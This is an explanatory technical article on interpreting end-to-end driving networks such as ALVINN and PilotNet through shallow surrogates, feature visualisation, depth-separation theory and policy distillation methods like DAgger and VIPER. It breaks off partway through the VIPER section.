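# Explaining deep driving controllers with shallow surrogate networks and feature visualisation

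## Deep driving controllers and two ways to explain them

A deep driving controller is a neural network that turns a car's sensor readings into a driving decision. Its input is usually one or more camera images, sometimes combined with distance readings from radar or lidar, a laser range finder. Its output is either an action, such as a steering angle, or a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next stretch of road. Any network with either kind of output is a control network. Between the input and the output are layers of simple arithmetic units, and a network with many layers is called "deep". Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs.

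An end-to-end model uses one network for the whole route from sensor to decision. The older, modular design uses separate programs for perception, localisation, planning and control, which pass their results on in sequence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh et al., 2021) points out that separate components make a system easier to explain and debug, though each component's errors flow into the next. An end-to-end model has no such handover points, so an engineer can inspect every weight and repeat every multiplication and still be unable to explain why the car swerved.

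There are two broad ways to explain a deep driving controller. One is to fit a much smaller model, called a surrogate, to what the deep network computes, and study the smaller model instead. The other is feature visualisation, which displays the patterns the network has learned to respond to, or marks where in an image it responds. Both make the network easier to understand by leaving something out.

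### ALVINN, a network small enough to draw

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a network small enough to describe almost in full, to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs: 960 for a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 for a coarse laser range image, and one for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous frame. The inputs fed a single hidden layer of 29 units, which fed 45 output units representing turns from sharp left to sharp right, plus one that passed the road's relative brightness on to the next frame. The van took the turn whose unit was most active. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 synthetic road images, and it then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at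 half a metre per second.

With only one hidden layer, each weight from the camera to a hidden unit belongs to one pixel. Pomerleau could therefore arrange a unit's weights in the shape of the camera image and look at them. After training on roads of a single width, a typical hidden unit was a filter for two light-coloured roads, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right or in the centre. Its outgoing weights favoured a slight left turn and a slight right turn. After training on roads of many widths, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road and supported a broad range of steering directions. The broad range makes sense because the left edge alone doesn't determine where the centre is when the road's width is unknown.

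The pictures also showed small weights from the range finder, which suggested that the network steered mainly by video. Pomerleau checked this by feeding the network a constant, obstacle-free range image while it drove, and the driving did not get noticeably worse. This is an early example of an intervention, in which a researcher changes an input or an internal value and observes whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts.

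Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later, smaller version with 960 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs. It learned from a human driver's steering in about five minutes. Five pictures of the weights, one per hidden unit, covered the entire hidden layer. After the network was trained on a two-lane highway, these pictures showed diagonal bands, which Pomerleau identified as detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge.

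Each of those detectors is a feature, a pattern in the input to which a unit, or a direction in a layer's activity, responds. And ALVINN is a shallow network, one with at most one or two layers between input and output. (The limiting case is a linear model, which has none and simply adds up weighted inputs.)

### PilotNet, from camera image to turning radius

In 2016 a group at the chip maker NVIDIA applied ALVINN's idea with far more data and computing power. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes their network, which they later named PilotNet. It has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 5,000 weights in the five-unit ALVINN.

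The network receives an image from a single camera behind the windscreen as three planes, one for brightness and two for colour. The first of its nine layers rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule that training does not change. The next five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a feature map, a new image that is bright wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. The first three convolutional layers use 5 by 5 kernels that move two pixels at a time, so each map has about half the height and width of the one before. The last two use 3 by 3 kernels that move one pixel at a time. Because each kernel uses the same weights at every position, the network has about 27 million connections but only 250,000 parameters.

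Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below, then reduce the maps to a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite but 1/r is zero, so using the inverse avoids infinite values. Left turns are negative and right turns positive, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres gives 0.005.

NVIDIA's engineers designed the convolutional layers to act as an encoder, which turns the image into features, and the fully connected layers to act as a control head, which turns features into a decision. But they warned that, since training adjusts all the layers together, "it is not possible to make a clean break" between the two. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) repeated the warning in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, writing of "no hard boundary".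 The convolutional layers may therefore do some of the steering, and some feature extraction may happen after them.

PilotNet learned by imitation. The group recorded about 72 hours of people driving, kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, and paired each video frame x with the driver's steering y = 1/r. Training then minimised the mean squared error over all N frames,

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

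where f(x) is the network's output. The group raised the share of curved road in the data to remove a bias toward driving straight.

Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so a recording of good driving contains few examples of how to get back. Pomerleau had dealt with this by shifting each camera image sideways in software and correcting the steering direction to match. NVIDIA used side cameras and transformed images for the same purpose, with labels that would bring the car back in two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test robot that followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. The engineers suspected that it could recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images to the training data, it stayed on the path.

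That failure shows why open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different results. An open-loop test compares a model's outputs with recorded data. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, so its actions affect its later inputs. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* that the network's predictions during training have no effect on which frame comes next, whereas on the road each action changes the next view, and the car can end up in situations unlike anything in the recordings.

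NVIDIA therefore built a closed-loop simulator from real video, warping each recorded frame to match where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and subtracted six seconds from the time counted as autonomous, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy. On a typical road trip in New Jersey, the real car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. By 2020, the best version averaged around 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers.

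The other common training method is reinforcement learning. Here nobody supplies the right action. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one, say for progress, with a penalty for collisions. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are now successive rewards and γ, a number of at most one, makes later rewards count for less whenever it is below one. This needs no recorded driver, though it can take a great deal of practice. It also makes the finished controller harder to question. With imitation an engineer can at least look up what a person did in a similar frame. A controller trained on rewards may brake because of something it stands to gain or lose several seconds later, and no label records what that was.

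PilotNet soon stopped producing steering angles, because the same angle leads to different paths on different cars and road surfaces and doesn't show where the car is heading. The 2020 version instead outputs seven trajectories, including staying in the lane, the first and second halves of a lane change to either side, and taking the left or right branch of a fork. A separate navigation system picks one. In many current driving systems, the planner, which is the part that chooses the trajectory, generates a set of candidates, scores each one and selects the best. For such a planner, the natural question is why one candidate scored higher than another.

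### What depth took away

Plots of ALVINN's hidden weights looked like roads because those weights connected directly to image pixels. In PilotNet, only the first convolutional layer takes the image as input. A weight in the fourth layer connects one feature map to another, and its meaning depends on every earlier layer, so plotting these weights no longer produces a picture that looks like a road.

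There is a more basic obstacle, which would remain even if the drawings were clear. The weights are the same when the car brakes as when it doesn't. Whatever made it brake at one particular moment lies in how the weights combined with that moment's image, and a list of weights contains no images. (PilotNet's first test car is an odd example here, since the network only steered and the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control handled the speed. For a network that also controls the brakes, the problem is the same.)

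An engineer reading a network's weights would also have little chance of spotting that it had learned a misleading cue. NVIDIA's shifted training images assumed a flat world, so anything that stood above the ground, such as a utility pole, came out distorted. The distortion depended on how far the software had shifted the image, so a network could get the right training answer from bent poles rather than from the road. It would then have learned a cue that doesn't exist in real driving. The 2020 team varied the recording cameras to discourage this.

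One can look at the activity inside the network instead of at its weights. The 2016 paper shows the first two layers' feature maps for two images. For an unpaved road the maps traced the road's outline, and for a forest they contained mostly noise. The group concluded that the network had learned to detect useful road features from steering data alone. Two images are fair evidence that the outline is present in the early layers, but they don't establish that the steering depends on it. The group therefore built and tested a saliency map, which marks the pixels credited with the most influence on the output.

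In 2020, NVIDIA's engineers wrote that "high performance inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability", citing their experience with patched and snow-covered roads where hand-written rules would struggle. That is a good argument against hand-written rules, but a weaker one against a small model fitted to a trained network, because such a model needn't rely on rules a person thought of. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, also describe a trade-off between performance and transparency, but they add that it is arguably non-existent in some cases. Deciding between these views requires measurement, and therefore exact definitions of the terms.

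### Three places for a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to reproduce what a deep network, or one part of it, computes. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the original on stated inputs. Transparency is how well a person can follow, predict or check a model from its own description. Kuznietsov and colleagues call roughly this property interpretability and use "transparency" more broadly, to include documentation and standards.

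For a network f and a surrogate g, one common measure of fidelity is

1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

The score equals one for a perfect copy and zero for a surrogate that always outputs the network's average. The choice of test inputs matters as much as the formula. If 95% of the test frames show a straight highway, a surrogate that outputs zero steering for every image will have a tiny average error, but it will leave the road at the first bend. Dividing the error by the variance of the network's outputs exposes this failure, but no formula can measure how a surrogate behaves in conditions missing from the test set. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that it is difficult to quantify how faithfully surrogates represent their parent models. This dependence on the test inputs is probably a large part of the reason.

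What fidelity has to measure also depends on where the surrogate stands.

A surrogate can serve as a description of the deep network while the network goes on driving. An engineer might fit a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, to PilotNet's steering and find that the output swings left whenever the right lane line comes close. Fidelity here means agreement with the network over the situations she wants explained. A bad surrogate used this way misleads its reader but doesn't affect the car's driving. Matching outputs are only weak evidence that the surrogate and the network use the same features. On many roads the lane line and the guard rail run side by side, so a surrogate that uses the line can consistently agree with a network that uses the rail. Erasing the line from the image and running both again would reveal the difference.

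A shallow surrogate can replace the original network and drive the car itself. It is usually made by policy distillation, which trains a small model on the decisions of a large trained controller. The description then can't be false, because people are reading the model that steers. Any loss in copying the original affects the driving instead. A slight disagreement with the original puts the car slightly off its line, so the next camera image is one the original would never have received, and the errors can compound. Testing fidelity therefore requires a closed-loop check of whether the small model keeps the car on the road as well as the large one did, and whether it fails in the same places. Someone investigating a crash that the old network caused would learn little from its replacement.

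A surrogate can also replace some of the network's layers. In PilotNet, one might replace the three fully connected layers with a linear model that reads the last feature maps. Measuring fidelity then means checking both how closely the substitute matches the output of the original layers and how much it changes the final driving decision. If other layers follow the substitute, they may amplify a small error, so a close match can still lead to a very different decision. Only the substituted part becomes readable. A linear control head might show that feature 41 pushes the steering left, but feature visualisation is still needed to find out what feature 41 represents. PilotNet also has no clear boundary between feature extraction and control, and if part of the steering is already computed in the convolutions, the linear head contains only part of the decision.

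### Who needs the explanation

The fidelity an explanation needs depends on who it is for. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts people into end users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers, and each group needs a different level of detail.

Developers want to find and fix faults. They can cope with technical detail, and they need fidelity across all the conditions in which the car will drive, including rare ones. If a surrogate smooths over a quirk like the one involving the bent utility poles because it seldom affects the average error, it hides the kind of fault they are looking for.

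A safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to take over, has a second or two to react. That is too little time to use a decision tree, but enough to use a forecast of what the car is about to do. NVIDIA's test cars carry a monitor that shows the planned trajectory, and an operator who sees it bend toward a barrier can grab the wheel before the car follows it. Ordinary drivers who share the driving with the car are in a similar position. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) distinguishes them from passengers, who take no part in the driving.

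Accident investigators have plenty of time, but they need to explain one past moment. Omeiza and colleagues cite a case posed by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and there are no eyewitnesses. Investigators would have to rely on the car's own records, and the US National Transportation Safety Board has called for better event recording in such vehicles. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest keeping logs that pair each action with an explanation. The usefulness of those logs would depend on the explanations' fidelity at the moment of the crash, and high average fidelity over millions of uneventful frames wouldn't show that. If the car also stores the sensor input and the exact version of the network, investigators can rerun the decision and test which changes to the scene would have altered it.

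Passengers want a short reason in ordinary words. Omeiza and colleagues don't expect laypeople to understand even an interpretable model quickly, so a shallow surrogate can at best provide information that a person or program turns into a short explanation. That explanation should lead passengers to trust the car about as much as it deserves. However, passengers can't check the explanation against the network, and a plausible but wrong reason will reassure them as much as a true one.

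## How much of a deep network a shallow one can reproduce

In principle, a network with a single hidden layer can copy almost any deep controller as closely as anyone likes. This follows from the universal approximation theorem, an early version of which George Cybenko proved in 1989. It concerns networks of the form

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where x is a list of d inputs, m is the number of hidden units, the a's, w's and b's are adjustable weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Cybenko's σ was continuous and tended to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Take any continuous function f on the cube [0,1]ᵈ and any tolerance ε above zero. Then some choice of m and of the weights makes F differ from f by at most ε at every point of the cube. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, review the later extensions, including a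 1993 proof that any continuous σ will do unless it is a polynomial. Pixel values have fixed limits and PilotNet's steering varies continuously with them, so some one-hidden-layer network steers almost exactly as PilotNet does.

The theorem does not specify how large m must be. For a function of one input whose slope never exceeds C, one can cut the interval into about C/ε steps and use one unit for each. Mukherjee and Talukdar also describe a version for d inputs, with two hidden layers, which divides the cube into cells of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units. For ALVINN's 960 video pixels, with each brightness range cut into ten, that comes to 10⁹⁶⁰ units. This construction uses more units than necessary. In 1993 Andrew Barron identified a class of functions, roughly those without too much rapid oscillation, for which the guaranteed average error shrinks like 1/√m, so quadrupling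 the units halves it. Whether a deep network has a shallow copy of practical size therefore depends on the function it computes. The theorem also does not provide a way to find the weights by training.

### A function that needs depth

The standard example of a function that is cheap for a deep network and expensive for a shallow one uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Two such units make a tent:

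T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, which makes two straight pieces. T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1 in each half of the interval, so a second tent applied to T(x) traces its full shape twice, the second time in reverse. The result has two peaks and four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies use 2k units in k layers and produce 2ᵏ pieces.

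A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of its units. If the input is a single number, each ReLU adds at most one bend, so n units give at most n + 1 linear pieces. A deep network can compute some functions with 2^k pieces using only 2k units, while a shallow network needs at least 2^k − 1 units to reproduce them exactly. For k = 10, the function has 1,024 pieces, and the deep network needs 20 units while the shallow one needs at least 1,023. For k = 20, the deep network needs 40 units and the shallow one at least 1,048,575.

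The same limit applies to approximate copies. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, labelled 2ᵏ evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1. The composed tents classify every point correctly, while a shallow network gets at least a sixth of them wrong unless its size grows exponentially with k. The proof relies on the fact that a network with l layers of m ReLUs has at most (2m)ˡ linear pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with l but only polynomially with m. In a more general theorem, Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, constructed networks with on the order of k³ layers that no network with on the order of k layers can approximate without about 2ᵏ units. That theorem also covers convolutional networks and sums of decision trees, so switching to trees, another popular kind of surrogate, doesn't avoid the limit.

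Telgarsky's examples need more and more layers, but Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a single extra layer can be enough. They constructed functions of d inputs that two hidden layers can represent with a number of units polynomial in d, but that one hidden layer cannot approximate without exponentially many. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, extended this to deeper networks and proved that at every fixed depth there are functions for which one more layer saves exponentially many units.

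These are rather extreme worst cases. Ten composed tents have a slope of 1,024, so moving the input by a thousandth can swing the output from one end of its range to the other. Safran's functions need a similarly exponential scale, either in their steepness or in how far their inputs spread. By contrast, he cites a result by Hsu and colleagues that one hidden layer of polynomial width is enough for any fixed accuracy if the inputs are spread evenly over a cube and the function's slope is bounded. A good steering function shouldn't jump from full left to full right at a tiny change in brightness, which is some reason to hope that a shallow network can reproduce it.

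That reason is limited, because a polynomial can still be enormous when the inputs are pixels (960 cubed is about 885 million), and camera images aren't spread evenly over a cube. Depth also helps with functions that nobody designed to be difficult. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) gives evidence that, for polynomials such as the product of n inputs, going from one hidden layer to k reduces the number of units needed from exponential in n to exponential in the k-th root of n. With 16 inputs and two hidden layers, the exponent falls from roughly 16 to roughly 4. The theory can't settle whether a particular trained network has a shallow copy of reasonable size, so someone has to try to make one.

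### Shallow copies of trained networks

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones at identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in the TIMIT speech recordings. The teacher averaged the outputs of nine deep convolutional networks. The students, called mimic networks, had one hidden layer and no convolutions, and learned from the teacher's outputs instead of the correct labels.

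The choice of output mattered. A classifier first computes a score zₖ for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Logits of 10, 20 and 30 become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student trained on these probabilities learns mainly from the third and may learn little from the other two. Logits of −10, 0 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, even though the teacher computed very different values for the two inputs. Ba and Caruana therefore trained the student to minimise the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's, which worked better than the alternatives they tried. PilotNet's original output was already a plain number, so a copy could be trained on it directly. For a planner that scores candidate trajectories, training the student only on the winning trajectory would lose the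 same kind of information.

A shallow network with 8,000 hidden units and about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the correct labels and 21.6% when trained on the teacher's logits. The second result was slightly better than the 21.9% of a network with three hidden layers and the same number of parameters. Better weights for the shallow network therefore existed, but ordinary training had failed to find them. A student with 400,000 hidden units and about 180 million parameters reached 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single convolutional network with 13 million parameters. No student matched the teacher's 18.5%. Ba and Caruana saw little sign that the shallow networks were limited by capacity and mostly blamed the training methods.

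Images were harder in the same paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. In preliminary tests, networks without convolutions did poorly at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave the student one convolutional layer. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) point out in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* that this student was still several points less accurate than its teacher, despite being 30 times larger.

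Urban and colleagues then ran a stricter version of the experiment. Their teacher combined the outputs of 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, and classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. They limited the students to between 1 million and 31.6 million parameters and automatically searched layer widths and training settings, so that a poor result would be hard to blame on careless training.

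| Student of the 93.8% teacher | 1 million parameters | 31.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

Depth without convolution bought very little. Among the convolutional students it bought a lot: the smallest student with two convolutional layers beat the largest with one. (Each convolutional student also had one fully connected layer, so the student with one convolution had two hidden layers and was still shallow.)

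These percentages measure agreement with the correct labels, but they also limit how closely a student can match the teacher. If the teacher is right on 93.8% of the images and the student on 70.2%, the two must disagree on at least 23.6% of them. For the best shallow student with a convolution, the minimum is 6.1%. The actual disagreement may well be larger, since two models can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

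Convolution probably matters so much because a fully connected layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann note in *Scaling MLPs* (2023) that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make no difference to such a network. A convolutional layer that has learned to detect a lane line in one part of the image can detect it everywhere, whereas a fully connected layer has to learn it again for each position.

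Bachmann and colleagues also found that large amounts of data can make up for much of the lack of convolutions. Their best network without convolutions reached 75.4% accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10. When they first trained similar networks on about 12 million other images, the best reached roughly 95%. These networks had 6 to 12 blocks of layers, so the result weakens the case for convolution but not for depth. They also learned from labels rather than from a teacher, so they provide only indirect evidence about copying.

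### Steering from forty numbers

The results are different when the input is a short list of measurements instead of an image. In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle*, Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot (2021) replaced a conventional steering program, a model predictive controller, with small networks. At every time step, the original controller searches for the next 20 steering commands that would keep a simple mathematical model of the car closest to a reference path, then carries out the first command and discards the rest. The search takes 6.75 milliseconds per step.

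The networks received 40 numbers, the coordinates of 20 points on the path ahead, measured from the car. They learned to reproduce the controller's steering angle on straight, wavy and spiral paths. Costa Vianna and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test in which the networks drove two laps of a simulated race track at a constant 3 metres per second, and compared the route with the original controller's.

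A network with three hidden layers of 10 units did about as well as one with a single hidden layer of 80. The deeper network has 641 parameters and the shallower one 3,361, by a simple count of weights and offsets, but both are tiny and ran in about six microseconds. With more units per layer, the shallow networks tended to be more accurate, possibly because the deeper ones had begun to overfit their training paths. The network with three layers of 10 stayed within 0.39 centimetres of the original controller's route, and within 0.17 with a different activation function. Training data mattered more than the choice of layers or activation function. A network trained only on straight paths strayed by up to 4.6 centimetres.

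Other work on predictive control also suggests that worst-case theory is a poor guide to how large a control network needs to be. In *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control* (2025), the theoretical estimate for a network 64 units wide was 8,721,411 layers, but four were enough to reach the target error.

The racing result is limited to a simulated car moving at one speed along a ready-made path. The network copied an optimisation program, so the experiment measures how hard the steering function is to reproduce and does not directly test copying a trained deep network. Costa Vianna and colleagues also report that earlier studies disagree about depth, with one finding no significant gain from extra layers and another finding that a deep network did better than a single layer.

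Even so, most of the difficulty in copying a camera-based controller with a shallow network is probably in the encoder. A control head that works on a few dozen features has a task much more like the racing one, so it is reasonable to try replacing it with a small network. By the same reasoning, policy distillation should work best on controllers that receive positions and speeds instead of images. The argument gets weaker as the number of inputs to the head grows from dozens to thousands.

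### Shallow and still unreadable

A shallow copy can also be accurate without explaining anything. Pomerleau could understand the later ALVINN from five pictures, one per hidden unit. Ba and Caruana's largest student would need 400,000 pictures, which would take about 46 days to view without a break at ten seconds each. The viewer would still have to work out what the sum of all those units does. Even the 80-unit steering network has 3,361 parameters to interpret.

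A shallow network that reproduces a deep one exactly doesn't necessarily make it easier to explain. Villani and Schoots (2023) proved in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* that a network with three hidden layers can reproduce any deep ReLU network exactly, if some weights can be infinite. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each. In the shallow version, the first layer determines which side of every boundary the input lies on, the second identifies the region, and the third selects the region's formula. The width grows with the number of regions, and in the worst case the time needed to find them all doubles with each unit in the original network.

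Villani and Schoots call the result transparent, which is fair for one input at a time, since a reader can look up the formula that applies and see how much each input variable counts. But an engineer can get the same formula directly from the deep network by noting which units are active and multiplying the weights together. The shallow version can also be a worse description of the whole function. For the ten composed tents, it is a table of 1,024 regions, each with its own formula, while the deep network repeats one step ten times, folding the interval in half and stretching it back to full length.

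## Fitting a small model to a whole driving policy

Policy distillation trains a small model, the student, to copy the decisions of a large trained controller, the teacher. The student can work from a few measurements, such as the car's position and heading in its lane, even if the teacher steers by camera, as long as the engineers record both the image and the measurements at each moment.

### From recorded states to a student

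An engineer first collects states, the situations in which the controller must output an action, usually by letting the controller drive and recording its inputs. She then runs the controller on each state and stores the action as that state's label. This takes so little computing time that she can label millions of states.

Next she chooses among a linear model, a network with one hidden layer and a decision tree. A tree tests one measurement at a time, such as whether the car is more than 0.3 metres left of centre, until it reaches a "leaf" that holds an action. CART, a standard tree-fitting program, builds the tree from the top down. It finds the measurement and threshold that best separate the teacher's actions, splits the data there, and repeats the search on each side. A tree of depth D has at most 2ᴰ leaves, or 8 at depth 3 and about a million at depth 20.

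A decision tree with one fixed steering angle per leaf steers in jumps, so a car near a threshold may switch back and forth between two angles. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a depth-limited tree that kept its teacher's 100% success rate on a control task. The evaluation also covered limit cycles (endless swings around the target) and chattering (rapid switching between actions).

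Training then adjusts the student to minimise its disagreement with the teacher. For a steering angle, the mean squared difference is a natural measure. The choice is less obvious for a controller that picks from a list of actions. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues compared three measures on deep Q-networks that play Atari video games. For each state s and action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward for taking a now and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. It then takes the action with the highest value.

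Students trained to match the teacher's Q-values by minimising squared error did worst in all four games tested. In Breakout they reached 34% of the teacher's score, compared with 78% for students that learned only the teacher's best action. The most successful students reached 95%. To train them, Rusu and colleagues divided the teacher's Q-values by 0.01, converted the results into probabilities, and trained the students to reproduce those probabilities.

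Squared error did badly because the best actions often have nearly equal Q-values. If the teacher's values are 10.02 for braking and 10.00 for coasting, a student that swaps them has a tiny squared error but picks the wrong action every time. Dividing the values by 0.01 before applying a softmax gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, which are much harder to confuse. Ba and Caruana's speech students had learned best from raw scores, so the right measure depends on what the teacher's outputs mean.

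Rusu and colleagues succeeded in their aim of producing small networks. Across ten games, students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters outscored the teacher on average, and students with 4%, or 62,000 parameters, reached 84% of its score. But these students were still convolutional networks, and even 62,000 weights are too many for a person to read.

The last step is to test the student, both on states held back from training and with the student in control. Agreement on recorded states can be high even when the student has learned little. *ReShap* (2026) compares trees, linear models and logistic models as students of game-playing networks. In two of its games, one teacher used a single action throughout the recorded play, so a student that always chose that action would agree perfectly.

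### A lane-keeping student with a small bias

Suppose that a deep controller keeps a car in a straight lane, and that its steering angle happens to follow a simple rule,

steering = −k₁ × lateral offset − k₂ × heading error.

The offset is the car's distance to the left of the lane centre in metres, and the heading error is the angle in radians by which the car points to the left of the lane. Positive steering is also to the left. With k₁ = 0.05 radians per metre and k₂ = 0.8, the controller steers right whenever the car is too far left or points too far left. An engineer fits a linear student that gets both gains exactly right but has a small bias:

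steering = −0.05 × offset − 0.8 × heading error + 0.005.

The bias is less than a third of a degree. If the teacher's recorded steering has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, the student's open-loop fidelity is 1 − 0.005²/0.05² = 0.99.

When the student drives, the car drifts left until the correction for its offset cancels the bias. It stops drifting when its heading error is zero and stops turning when its steering is zero. Both are true only when 0.05 × offset = 0.005, so the car settles 0.1 metres to the left of centre. That distance doesn't depend on the car's speed or k₂, but halving k₁ would double it to 0.2 metres.

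An offset of ten centimetres is tolerable in most lanes, but recordings of very good driving can hide a worse fault. If the teacher never strays more than 2 centimetres from the centre, the offset term never contributes more than 0.001 radians to the recorded steering. A student that omitted the term would be wrong by at most 0.001 radians on any frame, a fifth of the bias, but it would not steer back to the centre. If it also had the bias, the car would settle into a heading 0.00625 radians to the left. At 20 metres per second, it would then drift sideways by 12.5 centimetres every second, or a metre in eight seconds.

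To prevent this, the engineer needs frames from further out, labelled with what the teacher would do there.

### Compounding errors and DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let a drive last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher on the states the teacher visits. At each step the student has a chance ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take the car somewhere the training data never covered, where every one of the remaining steps, at most T of them, could go wrong. Adding this up over T steps gives

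student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + T²ε.

A one-minute drive at ten decisions per second has T = 600. With ε = 0.001, isolated mistakes would add up to 0.6 on average, but the bound on the extra cost is 360. In some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so no proof could remove the square in general.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer first fits a student to the teacher's own drives. The student then drives, and the teacher labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. The engineer adds these pairs to the data and fits a new student to all of it. She repeats this for many rounds and keeps the student that performs best in validation. In the lane-keeping case, the drifting student would supply frames from 0.5 metres out, the teacher would label them with a turn to the right, and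 the next fit would recover k₁.

The guarantee for DAgger is

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε′ + a constant.

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher drives from then on, and ε′ is the average error of the best available student on all the states that the successive students visited. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 5 and ε′ = 0.001, the extra cost of the 600-step drive is 3, plus the constant. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u grows with T, and the extra cost again grows with T². The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows with uT and a suitably convex error measure, which trees don't have. If the model class is too simple to fit the teacher on the students' states, ε′ stays large however long the process runs.

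Ross and colleagues tried this on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human player as the teacher. Their student was a linear model that computed the steering from the colours of a 25 by 19 pixel image, five times a second. The track floats in space, and students trained only on the player's laps kept falling off. Adding more laps didn't help, because the player's laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

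A deep network can label far more states than a person would have the patience for, and later work has generally taken the same approach. Rusu and colleagues let the teacher generate all the data, but *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) cites several studies in which distillation worked better when the student chose the actions. In driving, a half-trained student is unsafe on a public road, so the states have to come from a simulator. The teacher's labels may also be poor in places where it has never driven itself. Those labels still match what the teacher would do, which is all that an explanation needs, but a student that replaces the teacher will copy its bad recoveries.

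### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. But whether a car coasts or brakes gently for one step matters much more when a stopped lorry is ahead than on an empty, straight road. A small tree can't reproduce every decision, so its few questions should be used to reproduce the decisions that matter most.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this into DAgger and called the result VIPER. Each state gets a weight,

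weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward if the teacher continues from s, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore the loss from the worst possible action. If V is 100 in both driving examples and the worst action leaves 98 on the empty road but 0 behind the lorry, the weights are 2 and 100.

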